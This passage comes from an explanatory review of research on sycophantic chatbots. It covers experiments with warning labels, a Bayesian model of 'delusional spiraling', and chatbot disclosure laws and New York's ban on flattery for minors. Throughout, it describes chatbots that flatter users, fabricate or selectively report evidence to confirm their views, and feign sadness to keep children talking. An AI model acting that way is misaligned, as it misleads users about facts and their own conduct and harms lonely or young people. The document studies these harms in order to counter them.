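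Warnings may also fail outside personal quarrels. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found in a 2026 paper, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### A warning that reduced persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026) report the contrary result in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' political views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate".

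In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they answered questions about housing and chose which of two charities should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had started near the middle of the scale.

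Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that a warning reduced the shift in people's views by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. The reduction did not vary significantly between topics, or between factual and emotional appeals. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue. This more specific warning did no better than the general one. However, each group had only about 400 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

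The evidence that the warning helped is stronger than the evidence that it reduced the shift by about half, a figure that depends on how the results are averaged. People who saw no warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points, or about a quarter. The headline figure instead averages the percentage reductions for each topic and style of appeal, which weights the results differently. The average shift without a warning is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3 points. Some of it may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and the chatbot was usually arguing in that direction.

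Unlike the banners, the warning did not significantly lower trust. Trust in generative AI was less than one point out of 100 lower than in the group that saw no warning. Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about one chatbot, so someone could have distrusted the political chatbot without trusting generative AI less. Still, a designer who tested Orchinik and Rand's warning only by asking about trust in AI might have discarded it.

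The paragraph also never mentions a bad outcome. It tells people that somebody may be trying to manipulate them. This is further evidence against the argument's first premise, that warnings work by making people expect harm. The warning resembles the video about gambling companies' tactics, since people took up fewer "free bets" after watching it.

### How different the results are

A reduction of 48% and an effect of 0.09 standard deviations are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Orchinik and Rand's standard errors allow a rough conversion, which puts the warning's effect in both experiments at about 0.14 or 0.15 standard deviations of the variation that remained after accounting for people's initial views. Ibrahim and colleagues' intervals for how strongly people believed they were right include effects of that size. The political warning's effect would probably look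 even smaller if it were measured, like Ibrahim and colleagues' effects, against all the variation in people's final views.

The two experiments may not contradict each other on whether a warning can change a belief. Orchinik and Rand could detect a small effect more easily because they asked for people's views both before and after the conversation. The experiments do seem to really differ on willingness to repair, because the interval for the longest banner rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

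If the difference is real, it has several possible causes:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's position | Supports the user | Usually opposes the user |
| Content of the warning | It may agree when you are wrong | It may have a motive to persuade or manipulate you |
| Timing | Banner during the conversation | Paragraph before the conversation |
| Topic | The user's own quarrel | Housing and other political issues |
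| Outcome | Belief in being right, willingness to repair | Political attitudes |
| Measurement | After the conversation | Before and after the conversation |

The chatbot's position is the most obvious candidate. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on a theory that people resist persuasion when they recognise it. They cite a 1977 study in which Petty and Cacioppo found that people prepared counterarguments when they knew in advance that a message would attack their views. A woman who opposes a higher minimum wage already has arguments to use against a chatbot that favours one. The man with the hurt friend would have to think of his friend's arguments and use them against himself, while a chatbot was telling him that he had done nothing wrong. He may not feel that anyone is trying to persuade him, since the chatbot agrees with what he already thought.

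Naming a motive may also matter. Users could read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" as describing an honest mistake or good manners. A banner that said the company profits when users enjoy their conversations would give them a reason to be suspicious. But Orchinik and Rand did not compare their warning with one that described one-sided answers without mentioning a motive, so the motive may have added nothing.

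People who read a paragraph before a conversation have nothing else competing for their attention, whereas people can ignore a banner once they start typing. In the gambling experiment described earlier, far more people recalled a pop-up than a static sign. If many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants ignored the banner, its effect on those who read it would be larger than the average effect across all participants. But enough people read it to lower the chatbot's average rating.

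The topic alone probably can't explain the difference, since Marvel and Ju's labels failed in political discussions. How researchers measured the outcome might explain some of it. A man who has just rated his support for denser housing at 30 out of 100 can answer 30 again to show that he wasn't manipulated. A warning gives him a reason to do this, whether or not the conversation changed his view. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had no earlier answer to repeat.

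### Why distrust might leave influence intact

If warnings do fail to reduce sycophancy's influence, researchers need to explain how people can distrust a chatbot and still adopt its view of a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change people's deliberate judgement of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings of being understood, validated and cared for. Their warning banners did not change those feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues also reported that, in the separate research on people's social lives, users who chose a sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best.

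This explanation is consistent with the results but far from proven. The banners changed neither the feelings nor the influence, so the results cannot show that one causes the other. The political evidence also fits the explanation poorly. In the earlier experiments that Hedrih describes, one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that their warning worked less well against emotional appeals, although an emotional speech about housing is very different from sympathy after a quarrel. The explanation may be right for personal advice but wrong for politics. Researchers could test it by keeping a chatbot's verdict on the quarrel the same and varying only how warmly it responds.

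Research on flattery by businesses provides some support. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta showed people an advertisement in which a store praised their fashion sense, obviously to get them to shop there. People discounted the compliment when they had time to think, but their automatic reactions to the store remained favourable and affected their later behaviour more than their considered opinions did. A chatbot user who has read a warning may likewise rate the chatbot lower on a questionnaire but still open it after the next quarrel. If so, the fall in stated likelihood of returning overstates how much the banners would reduce actual use.

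The comparison with chatbots is limited because Chan and Sengupta measured how people felt about the flatterer, while Ibrahim and colleagues studied how flattery affects people's view of their own conduct. A man could still like a store that called him stylish without believing that he dresses well.

Labels can affect whether people feel understood. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied both who wrote a supportive reply and who the recipient believed had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply.

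This result probably differs from that of the AI disclosure banner, which left feelings of being understood unchanged, because Yin and colleagues compared people who believed a human had written to them with people who believed an AI had. Someone who opens a chatbot doesn't believe a human is writing, so a banner has no false belief to correct. A disclosure could therefore matter where people might mistake a bot for a person, such as on a dating site, but achieve nothing on an app that everyone knows to be an AI.

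Ibrahim and colleagues' second explanation is that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant, partly because of the third-person effect described earlier. Participants were not asked whether the banner applied to them, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of this. A simple test would be to ask one group how much the chatbot had influenced them and another how much it would influence a typical user.

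Orchinik and Rand's results count against this explanation. Their general warning, which described what chatbots can do, worked even though it was as impersonal as the banners. Telling people that their chatbot had been instructed to persuade them had no detectable additional effect. But a user whose chatbot keeps disagreeing with him can see that the warning applies, whereas a user whose chatbot agrees with him can't tell from the agreement whether it is flattering him or he is right.

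Their third suggestion is that a warning may backfire by making people think they understand the chatbot and lower their guard. One of the two studies they cite for this, by Puppart and Aru, provides weak support. According to its title, a short lesson about AI "does not reduce over-reliance" on ChatGPT's wrong answers, but a lesson that backfired would increase it. If false confidence were the main effect of the banners, people who saw them should have become surer that they were right, but the estimates for all three banners point slightly the other way. False confidence could still cancel out part of a real benefit, and researchers could check by asking people how well they think they can spot flattery.

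A user might also take a warning seriously and reason well, but still be unable to work out how far to discount a reply. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that flattery can mislead even a perfectly rational user.

### An experiment to separate the causes

No study has yet changed one of the differences between these experiments while holding the others fixed. It would be easiest to start with Orchinik and Rand's design, using the same topics, paragraph and before-and-after questions. Researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that opposes or supports their view, and to a warning or no warning. If the warning reduced the shift in people's views only when the chatbot opposed them, the chatbot's position would be the cause.

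Such an experiment would have to be large. If the warning had an effect of 0.15 standard deviations on people with the opposing chatbot and none on people with the supportive one, researchers would need about 5,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many as Ibrahim and colleagues studied, though asking for people's views beforehand would reduce the number. The researchers would also need to recruit people with moderate views, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to become more extreme.

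Researchers would then have to make sure that the supportive chatbot had some influence for a warning to reduce, which is not guaranteed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people discussing policy changed their opinions about as often with a sycophantic chatbot as with an objective one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Comparison with a neutral chatbot would show how much of any shift came from flattery, and therefore what share of flattery's effect the warning removed.

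Later versions could vary the warning. One group would read that the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong, and another would read a warning of the same length that also gave a motive, such as keeping them as customers. Half of each group would see the warning on a separate page before the conversation, and half would see it as a banner during the conversation. Repeating the experiment with personal quarrels would show whether the topic matters, ideally using quarrels where the researchers had heard both sides and had some idea who was at fault.

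The experiment should also include a chatbot that gives candid advice. General warnings about false news made people doubt true headlines too. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test whether their warning weakens persuasion that benefits people. A warning that halved the influence of every chatbot would protect the man from flattery but also make him less likely to listen to one that told him to apologise.

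## Why a user who knows about sycophancy can still be misled

A user who believes a warning about flattery still doesn't know which replies the chatbot chose to please her. In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues published a mathematical model that shows how this can mislead her. The user in their model is unaffected by flattery and never makes a mistake in reasoning, so any false belief she forms comes entirely from the information she received.

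### One round of conversation

The user wants to know a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. In the model it is safe, but she starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
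3. The bot reports one piece of evidence to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

In an impartial reply, the bot picks one of its two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The sycophancy rate is the share of replies that are sycophantic.

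Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. According to the advertising trade site PPC Land, this threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act on a false belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

### How an unsuspecting user goes wrong

An unsuspecting user treats every reply as impartial. To her, a report of danger has a 3/5 chance of appearing if the vaccine is dangerous and a 2/5 chance if it is safe, so each one multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by 1.5. Each report of safety divides them by 1.5. She starts at odds of 1 to 1, and 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5^11 is about 86 and 1.5^12 is about 130, she passes 99% once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety.

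With an impartial bot this rarely happens, because only 40% of its reports point to danger. Even in an endless conversation, the chance that reports of danger ever outnumber the others by 12 is (0.4/0.6)^12, or about 0.8%.

A bot that flatters in every reply gives the user's own opinions back to her as evidence. Whatever she happens to say early on becomes more believable to her, so she says it more often. In the simulations, she became certain of the falsehood about half the time. Batista and Griffiths prove a similar result for a bot that draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user states. Each user becomes more and more certain, even though the average belief across many users stays exactly where it started.

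Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that fabricated evidence as often as the sycophantic one, but at random, ignoring the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every fabrication rate above zero.

### Misleading someone with true statements

An obvious remedy is to prevent the bot from lying. Suppose it can report only real evidence but still chooses which of its two pieces of evidence to report. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources but is still rewarded in training for pleasing users.

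When the user says that the vaccine is dangerous, this bot can support her unless both pieces of evidence point to safety. The chance that both do is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the bot can confirm her mistake 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot.

The bot also confirms the truth more often when she voices it, 84% of the time instead of 60%. While she is undecided, the two effects cancel out, and 40% of the reports she hears point to danger, just as with an impartial bot. But as she leans towards "dangerous", she says so more often, so the bot more often picks evidence to match. Once she is more than about 71% sure, most of what she hears points to danger and her error tends to grow. Hearing three more reports of danger than of safety is enough to make her that sure.

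If the conversation never ended and the bot always selected its evidence this way, an unsuspecting user would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood about 15% of the time. That is roughly 20 times as often as with an impartial bot, even though she would never have heard a false statement.

### What agreement is worth to an informed user

The informed user in the model knows that the bot may choose its replies to please her, but not how often it does. She at first treats every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and revises that estimate along with her view of the vaccine.

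In a simpler case, she knows that the bot is truthful but always picks evidence that supports her view if it has any. When she says that the vaccine is dangerous, the bot would agree 84% of the time if she were right and 64% of the time if she were wrong. If it agrees, she should therefore multiply her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, rather than 1.5. If it contradicts her, both pieces of evidence must have pointed to safety, so she should divide her odds by 2.25. If she knew instead that the bot always flattered her and lied when necessary, she should leave her odds unchanged, because it would agree whether or not she was right.

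When she does not know the rate, she has to infer it from how often the bot agrees with her. Suppose she says "dangerous" eight times and the bot confirms it every time. Starting from 50%, her confidence in the falsehood should now be:

| User | Bot | Confidence after eight confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | Either kind | 96% |
| Informed | Truthful, but may select | 92% |
| Informed | May lie | Just under 60% |

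If the bot may lie, even a thousand confirmations in a row could not raise the informed user's confidence above 60%, because she would increasingly attribute them to flattery. Her confidence can go higher only if the bot sometimes contradicts her, which makes it seem honest and its agreement more convincing. Moderate sycophancy is therefore harder to detect than extreme sycophancy.

Selective truth-telling is also hard to detect. A truthful bot that selects facts to flatter the user in every reply agrees with an undecided user 74% of the time, compared with 50% for an impartial bot. A lying bot that flattered in only about half its replies would agree just as often. The informed user can't dismiss the truthful bot's reports either, because they are real evidence.

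### Four simulated conditions

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1, for each combination of user and bot. The table shows when catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

| Bot | Unsuspecting user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| May lie | At every rate from 0.1 up, reaching about 50% of conversations at a rate of 1 | At rates from 0.1 to 0.5; spirals become rarer from 0.6 |
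| Truthful, but may select | At every rate from 0.1 up, though far less often than with the lying bot | At every rate from 0.2 up |

Informing users about sycophancy made spirals much less common. According to PPC Land, the chart of spirals for informed users with a lying bot runs only to 1.5%, while the one for unsuspecting users runs to 60%. But informed users still spiraled significantly more often at a sycophancy rate of 0.5, the average rate they expect at the start, than with an impartial bot. Among informed users, the truthful bot caused more spirals than the lying one.

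Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50-round conversations and counted only users who were 99% sure of the falsehood at the end. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of unsuspecting users were that sure. Among informed users, the share was below 0.2% at every sycophancy rate.

Konigsberg then had each user talk for ten rounds to a friend who trusted her. After a user had spent 50 rounds with a bot at a rate of 0.8, her friend's belief in the truth was 9.8 percentage points lower than if the bot had been impartial. When the user was informed, the friend's belief was 9.4 points lower. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much bias as uninformed users do.

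"Bias" may be the wrong word for much of this, because the friend may mostly have missed out on good information rather than picked up a false belief. An informed user who discounts a flattering bot stays close to 50%, so she has little to teach her friend, whereas a user of an impartial bot would have learned the truth and passed it on. Missing that information is still a harm of flattery, and warning the user cannot remove it.

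### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare their result with Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how a persuader can influence a rational person who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds, but he chooses how to investigate.

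The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, but each incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so she convicts all 60 while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor does not make the judge less accurate. She decides 70 out of 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. He also cannot raise her average estimate of guilt, because under Bayes' rule it must stay at 30% across all the cases. He succeeds because she needs only a 50% chance of guilt to convict. If she required 99%, his best investigation could lead her to convict only about 0.4% of innocent defendants, instead of 43%.

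How much a chatbot can influence an informed user depends on how sure she needs to be before she acts. Chandra and colleagues set that level at 99%, which may suit a decision to refuse a vaccine, but a man may decide not to apologise to a friend because he thinks he was probably in the right.

### A limit on the remaining risk

Mathematics limits how often an ideal informed user can go badly wrong. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. His chance of ever holding £99 is at most 1 in 99. If it were higher, he could plan to stop at £99 and expect to leave with more than £1, which is impossible in fair games. This is an example of Ville's inequality. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) states that the chance of such a fortune ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

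When the vaccine is safe, an ideal user's odds on "dangerous" behave like the gambler's fortune. For example, one such user knows that her bot is truthful but always selects. If she says the vaccine is dangerous, the bot confirms it with probability 0.64, which multiplies her odds by 1.3125, and contradicts it with probability 0.36, which multiplies them by 0.444. Her average multiplier is 0.64 × 1.3125 + 0.36 × 0.444 = 1, as in a fair game. An unsuspecting user multiplies her odds by 1.5 after a confirmation and by 0.667 after a contradiction. Her average multiplier is 1.2, so the limit does not protect her.

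The informed user doesn't know the sycophancy rate, but the same reasoning works if we average over all the rates she thinks possible. If she starts from even odds, she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99. The risk can be higher at particular rates, but even over the worst half of the range it averages no more than 2 in 99. An unsuspecting user with an impartial bot has a risk of up to 0.8%, because honest evidence sometimes points the wrong way by chance.

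Chandra and colleagues argue that even very small increases in risk matter, and quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. This is a good reason not to ignore the remaining risk, although an ideal user who understands sycophancy already avoids most of the danger.

The limit is higher if the user already leans towards the falsehood. If the man with the hurt friend was wrong but starts out 90% sure he was right, his odds start at 9 to 1, and he could become 99% sure in up to 9 out of 99 conversations. The limit is also higher if a lower level of certainty is enough to cause harm. Someone who starts at 50% could become 90% sure of a falsehood up to one time in nine. The actual rates could be lower.

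### Ideal users and real ones

The model of an informed user does not explain well why warning banners did not reliably reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Their chatbot always took the user's side, which is the kind of sycophancy an informed user detects most easily. In the eight-confirmation example, knowing that the bot may lie lowers confidence in the falsehood from 96% to under 60%. The banners should have had a large effect if they had made participants anything like the informed user.

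The informed user knows far more than a warning banner could tell anyone. She knows how reliable each piece of evidence is, how many pieces the bot can choose from, and exactly how a sycophantic reply works. She can also count every reply as new evidence, whereas a real chatbot may repeat the same argument in different words. In a quarrel, nobody knows how often honest replies would agree with the user, so there is no baseline for judging how often the chatbot agrees.

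People have some ability to account for an adviser's motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which an ideal Bayesian model best described how they do this, but it also cites a study in which people failed to guard against speakers who exploited how listeners would interpret a message. The sycophantic bot in the paper's own model exploits users in the same way, choosing each reply by predicting how an unsuspecting user will respond.

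Nobody knows the sycophancy rate of a real chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough guide, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. Those tests used medical and mathematical questions, and Batista and Griffiths report that models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A lower rate would mean less flattery, but it could put chatbots in the range where an informed user has the most trouble detecting it.

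The model's largest omission is everything besides beliefs. Its user gets no pleasure from agreement and never becomes attached to the bot, while real people who notice flattery sometimes welcome it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a love of flattery to a model of this kind. In their version, a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. They assume this love of flattery rather than measuring it, so their model cannot show how much it matters in practice.

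Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other problems people report, such as spending too much time with a chatbot and withdrawing from friends. If a woman knows that her chatbot flatters her but talks to it every night instead of calling anyone, she would still count as safe in the model as long as she believed nothing false.

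## Chatbot disclosure laws and measures that change the product

Most of the new chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human. The man asking about the weekend trip already knows this, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner with this information had no detectable effect. New York has also prohibited flattery by chatbots, but only for minors. Other measures change the chatbot's replies directly, which requires less of the user than a warning does.

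### What companies must tell users

In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect during 2027. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, but five cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

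New York's law took effect first, and *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) specifies the wording and timing of its notice. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has one rule for all users and stricter rules for those the company knows are minors. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act applies to all kinds of chatbots. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, providers must design interactive systems so that users learn they are dealing with a machine.

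| Law | What the notice must convey | When | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, all users | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day; then at least every three hours | November 2025 |
| California, all users | The chatbot is artificial and not human | Only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human | January 2026 |
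| California, known minors | The chatbot is AI, and the user should take a break | Break reminder at least every three hours | January 2026 |
| European Union, all users | The user is dealing with an AI system | By the first interaction, unless this is obvious | August 2026 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the European duty started on schedule. The EU gave some companies until December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

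These rules have large gaps. An adult in California may never see the notice on an app that everyone knows to be AI, and the European exception for obvious cases has much the same effect. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that New York's law doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins. If closing the app for five minutes starts a new interaction, someone could talk to a companion for most of a day and see a single notice.

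### How the notices compare with tested messages

The plainest banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested read "This chatbot is AI, not human", which is almost exactly what New York and California require. Neither state makes companies tell users that a chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong, and Tobey and colleagues describe no such requirement in the other ten states. California's third notice comes closest to a warning. Companies must tell all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but the notice doesn't name a harm or give a reason.

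California's break reminder resembles TikTok's prompt to teenagers after an hour of use, which barely reduced their time on the app. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would never see California's reminder.

The null result does not show that these laws fail at what their sponsors wanted, because legislators were mostly worried about attachment. Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but argued that they start to treat it as human and that a regular reminder interrupts this. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had one conversation of eight turns, so they had little attachment for a reminder to interrupt.

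### Reminders and lonely users

In February 2026, researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may not help those who are attached to it, and may even hurt them. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

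They first argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are not human. Several studies have found this, and the knowledge did not stop people from forming strong attachments. It may even help attachments form. People confide in a chatbot partly because a machine won't judge them or repeat their secrets at school, and they tend to feel closer to anyone they confide in. Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could therefore prompt them to confide in it more.

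Their second point is that reminders may cause distress. Some people who get real support from a chatbot are also sad that it isn't a person. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a reminder of this may deepen the loneliness. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear that reminders could encourage suicidal thoughts, because a user may come to see death as a way to join the chatbot. They cite a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

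Bores does not think users are confused, so the first point does not answer him, though it is a good reply to people who think they are. He and the researchers disagree about whether reminding users of something they already know weakens their attachment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's evidence mostly describes what attached users know and feel, and a single final message cannot show that a reminder would have made things worse. The AI disclosure in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not make people feel less understood, so most users probably find such a notice harmless. But that experiment did not recruit isolated people who had relied on a companion for months.

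Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns existing users of companion chatbots to receive reminders or not, then asks them about loneliness and attachment over several weeks. The trial would need safeguards for users in crisis. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when chatbots should send reminders and when they should pause them. New York's law does not allow a pause, since it requires the notice after three hours even if the user is grieving.

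### New York's ban on flattery for minors

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that regulates the replies themselves. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits companies from providing minors with any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Few people would defend some of these, such as replies that promote suicide or urge a child to keep secrets from adults. Others are common in ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Suppose a 15-year-old describes a quarrel with a friend. These are replies that the law might rule out:

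| Prohibited feature | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You did nothing wrong." |
| Personal opinions | "I think you should apologise." |
| Suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions | "I'm so sad to hear that." |
| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | "Are you lonely at school as well?" |
| Using personal matters learned more than 12 hours earlier | "Is this the friend who upset you last week?" |

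The second example shows that the law could also discourage candour. A chatbot could probably avoid the problem by leaving out "I think", or by asking how the friend might see things. The law is less clear on emotional validation. The clause on emotions seems to allow "Of course you were hurt" as a direct response to a child who has said so, but an official might still call it flattery.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, including general chatbots and companion apps. It exempts customer service bots, tools for research or technical help that cannot discuss anything else, and systems that businesses use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

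A ban like this does not depend on the user noticing, believing or remembering anything. It could protect a child who enjoys being flattered and would ignore any banner. But the man with the hurt friend is an adult, and so were the participants in the flattery experiments described earlier. How much flattery harms teenagers is still largely inferred from those adults.

### Vagueness, age checks and speech

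The law does not define flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Popular AI asks whether a chatbot could still tell a pupil "That's a smart question" (*New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, 2026). It also reports that an earlier draft prohibited flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, and that legislators dropped this condition.

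The attorney general can write rules to clarify the law, and could usefully base one on Klem and Peters' test of whether a chatbot tells each side of the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Such a rule would still allow compliments like "smart question" but would cover the behaviour that the experiments link to harm. It would miss some kinds of flattery, but companies could check their chatbots against it before release.

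The restrictions also affect adults, because a company may offer the prohibited features only if it has checked by an approved method that the user is not a minor. A user's own statement counts only if the user claims to be under 18. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, concludes that everyone gets the child's version until they prove they are adults. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council of New York State complained that compulsory age checks contradict the bill's definition of a minor as someone the company actually knows to be one. It also warned that the bill would cover educational and research tools that help children.

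The law addresses some of the privacy concerns. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. They must also delete the information after the attempt. A company could avoid the checks by removing the features for everyone in New York.

The objection about speech may be harder to answer. Social media labels ran into legal trouble because they compel companies to speak, whereas this law restricts what a company's product can tell users. Its drafters call the prohibited items "design features", and a judge who accepts that description might treat them like the personalised feeds that California may restrict. But nine of the twelve definitions begin with the word "generate", and judging whether a reply is flattering requires looking at its content. Courts have barely begun to decide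 whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the Florida lawsuit against Character.AI, the judge declined to hold that they were.

Supporters emphasise the worst cases. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, at the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Hochul said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends. Brinsa reports that the sponsors' memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users try to leave, so that guilt keeps them talking. These cases are strong reasons to ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or feigning emotions. They support the ban on flattery less directly, although a chatbot that affirms whatever it hears may also affirm a child's despair.

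California chose a different method in September 2026. Its new law makes developers assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show what they have done to reduce those risks, and submit to an independent audit. According to LaCasse, the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour. Audits leave companies more freedom to decide how to fix a problem, but their value depends on what the auditors measure.

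### What each measure asks of the user

Other measures take over some or all of the work that a warning leaves to the user.

| Measure | What the user has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a one-sided reply | Notice the label and discount that reply | Tests on people, but of labels on false news posts |
| Prompt to consider the other person | Stop and imagine the other side | Tests on people of a chatbot that offers several perspectives |
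| Questions in place of statements | Rephrase each message, or nothing if the chatbot does it | Tests on models only |
| Session limit | Set a limit or accept one, then stop | Tests on people, but of social media apps |
| Less sycophantic chatbot | Nothing | Tests on people of chatbots with different instructions; tests of training methods on models |

A system could label a flattering reply about a quarrel with a friend without judging who was right, because it could tell from the text alone that the reply considers only one side. The label could suggest asking the chatbot to argue the friend's case. However, nearly every reply about a quarrel might get the label, and users would soon stop noticing it. A company that can reliably detect one-sided replies could also have the chatbot rewrite them before anyone reads them. The main reason to prefer the label is that it lets users keep a one-sided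 reply if they want one.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could present several perspectives or interview users to help them reason. A chatbot could ask, "What would your friend say happened?", and an honest answer might change the user's mind. They did not test either idea in their experiment on warnings. But in separate research on people's social lives, they had designed a neutral chatbot to stay impartial and present multiple perspectives. After one conversation with it, people considered the other person's perspective no more than people who had used the sycophantic version. Being shown another perspective may therefore help less than having to describe it oneself, as an interview would require.

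Optional daily limits reduced social media use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and session limits on chatbots might likewise leave people more time for friends. But session limits are unlikely to stop a chatbot from assuring someone that he was right, which takes only a few minutes.

### Questions instead of statements

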